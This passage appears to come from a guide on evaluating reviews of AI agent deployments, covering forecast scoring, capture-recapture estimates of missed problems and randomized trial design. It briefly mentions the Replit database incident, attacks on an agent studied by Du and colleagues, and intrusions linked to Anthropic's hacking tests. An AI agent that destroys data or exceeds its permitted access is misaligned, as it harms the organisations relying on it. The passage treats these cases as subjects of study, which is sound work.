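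To check the forecasts, the company returns to the email assistant. The reviewer had given a 5% chance of a fourth misdirected reply in the first stage, and it didn't happen. In the 30 days after the expansion, six people pressed "do not ask again". Suppose the reviewer had also given a 20% chance that anybody would press it in that period.

| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
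| Incidents foreseen | 5 / 8 | 63% |
| Empty warnings | 7 / 28 | 25% |
| Brier score | (0.05² + 0.80²) / 2 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on real problems | 6 / 21 | 29% |

The reviewer would have scored better by answering 50% both times, entirely because of the forecast about the button. Two forecasts are too few to judge anybody's skill, but they suggest that the company is better at predicting its assistant than its staff. Eight incidents are also too few to measure the reviewers' success rate precisely. With five successes out of eight, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, so a rise to 70% next year would not be good evidence of improvement.

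The overlap between the reviewers gives a rough estimate of what both missed. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 15 problems, or 40%. If that reviewer finds 40% of all problems, then the 12 they found imply a total of

15 × 12 / 6 = 30,

of which nine are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice, both will notice the obvious problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The company should treat nine as a minimum, and could bring in a third reviewer with a different background to look for the rest.

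Goodhart's law applies to these scores too. A reviewer can reduce the share of empty warnings by leaving out anything doubtful, and two reviewers can raise their agreement by conferring. The scores are therefore safer to use for comparing methods than for judging people.

### Whether reviews reduce harm

All these measures show whether reviewers notice problems, but most studies of review methods don't measure whether fewer people are harmed as a result. They count the threats or risks that people find, or compare forecasts with real rates. Du and colleagues came closer by measuring successful attacks on an agent, but they used simulated tasks and tested a control rather than the review that might lead somebody to install it.

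The incidents offer some indirect evidence about how well the review methods work. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It could then notify the affected organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. This is a good argument for reviewing logs, though it would have been stronger if Anthropic had reviewed them in January. Nobody knows how many further intrusions the search prevented, because the tests that might have caused them didn't run.

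Comparing companies that review their agents with companies that don't would be misleading. Careful companies probably also have better passwords and more experienced administrators. They may even appear to have more incidents, because they look for them.

A fair trial would assign the reviews at random. For example, a large organisation about to give the same assistant to many departments could give them all the basic protections, since it would be wrong to withhold those. Half the departments, chosen by lot, would also get the full review before launch, with an inventory, a threat model, walkthroughs and a pilot. The other half would get a short approval, then the full review a year later.

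The organisation has to count harm in the same way in both groups. It can't rely on staff reports, because people who have just taken part in a pre-mortem are likely to report more. Investigators first decide which harms count. Then, without knowing which departments had the full review, they read an equal sample of logs from each department and plant the same test cases in each. They also record the hours each review took, the delay it caused and how many staff turned to private tools in the meantime, since a review that drives people to unapproved agents may do more harm than good.

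Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a department with the short approval has two serious incidents a year, and the full review halves that. If chance alone makes the numbers vary, each group needs *n* departments such that

*n* / √(3*n*) ≥ 2.8, which gives *n* ≈ 24.

Here *n* is the expected difference in incidents over a year, √(3*n*) is the typical size of chance variation in that difference, and 2.8 is the usual threshold for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If serious incidents are ten times rarer, each group needs about 235 departments. Departments also differ in their work and staff, which further raises the number needed. Few organisations could run a test this large alone, but several that use the same product could pool their results.

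An easier test would avoid the hindsight in the table. An organiser would collect descriptions of deployments as they stood before launch, including some that later had serious incidents and some with no known incident. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes would write warnings, and the organiser would score the warnings for both groups. The cases should be obscure, because most reviewers in this field will recognise the Replit database incident. A language model doing the review may recognise even obscure cases. The test would not measure whether a manager would have acted on the warnings.
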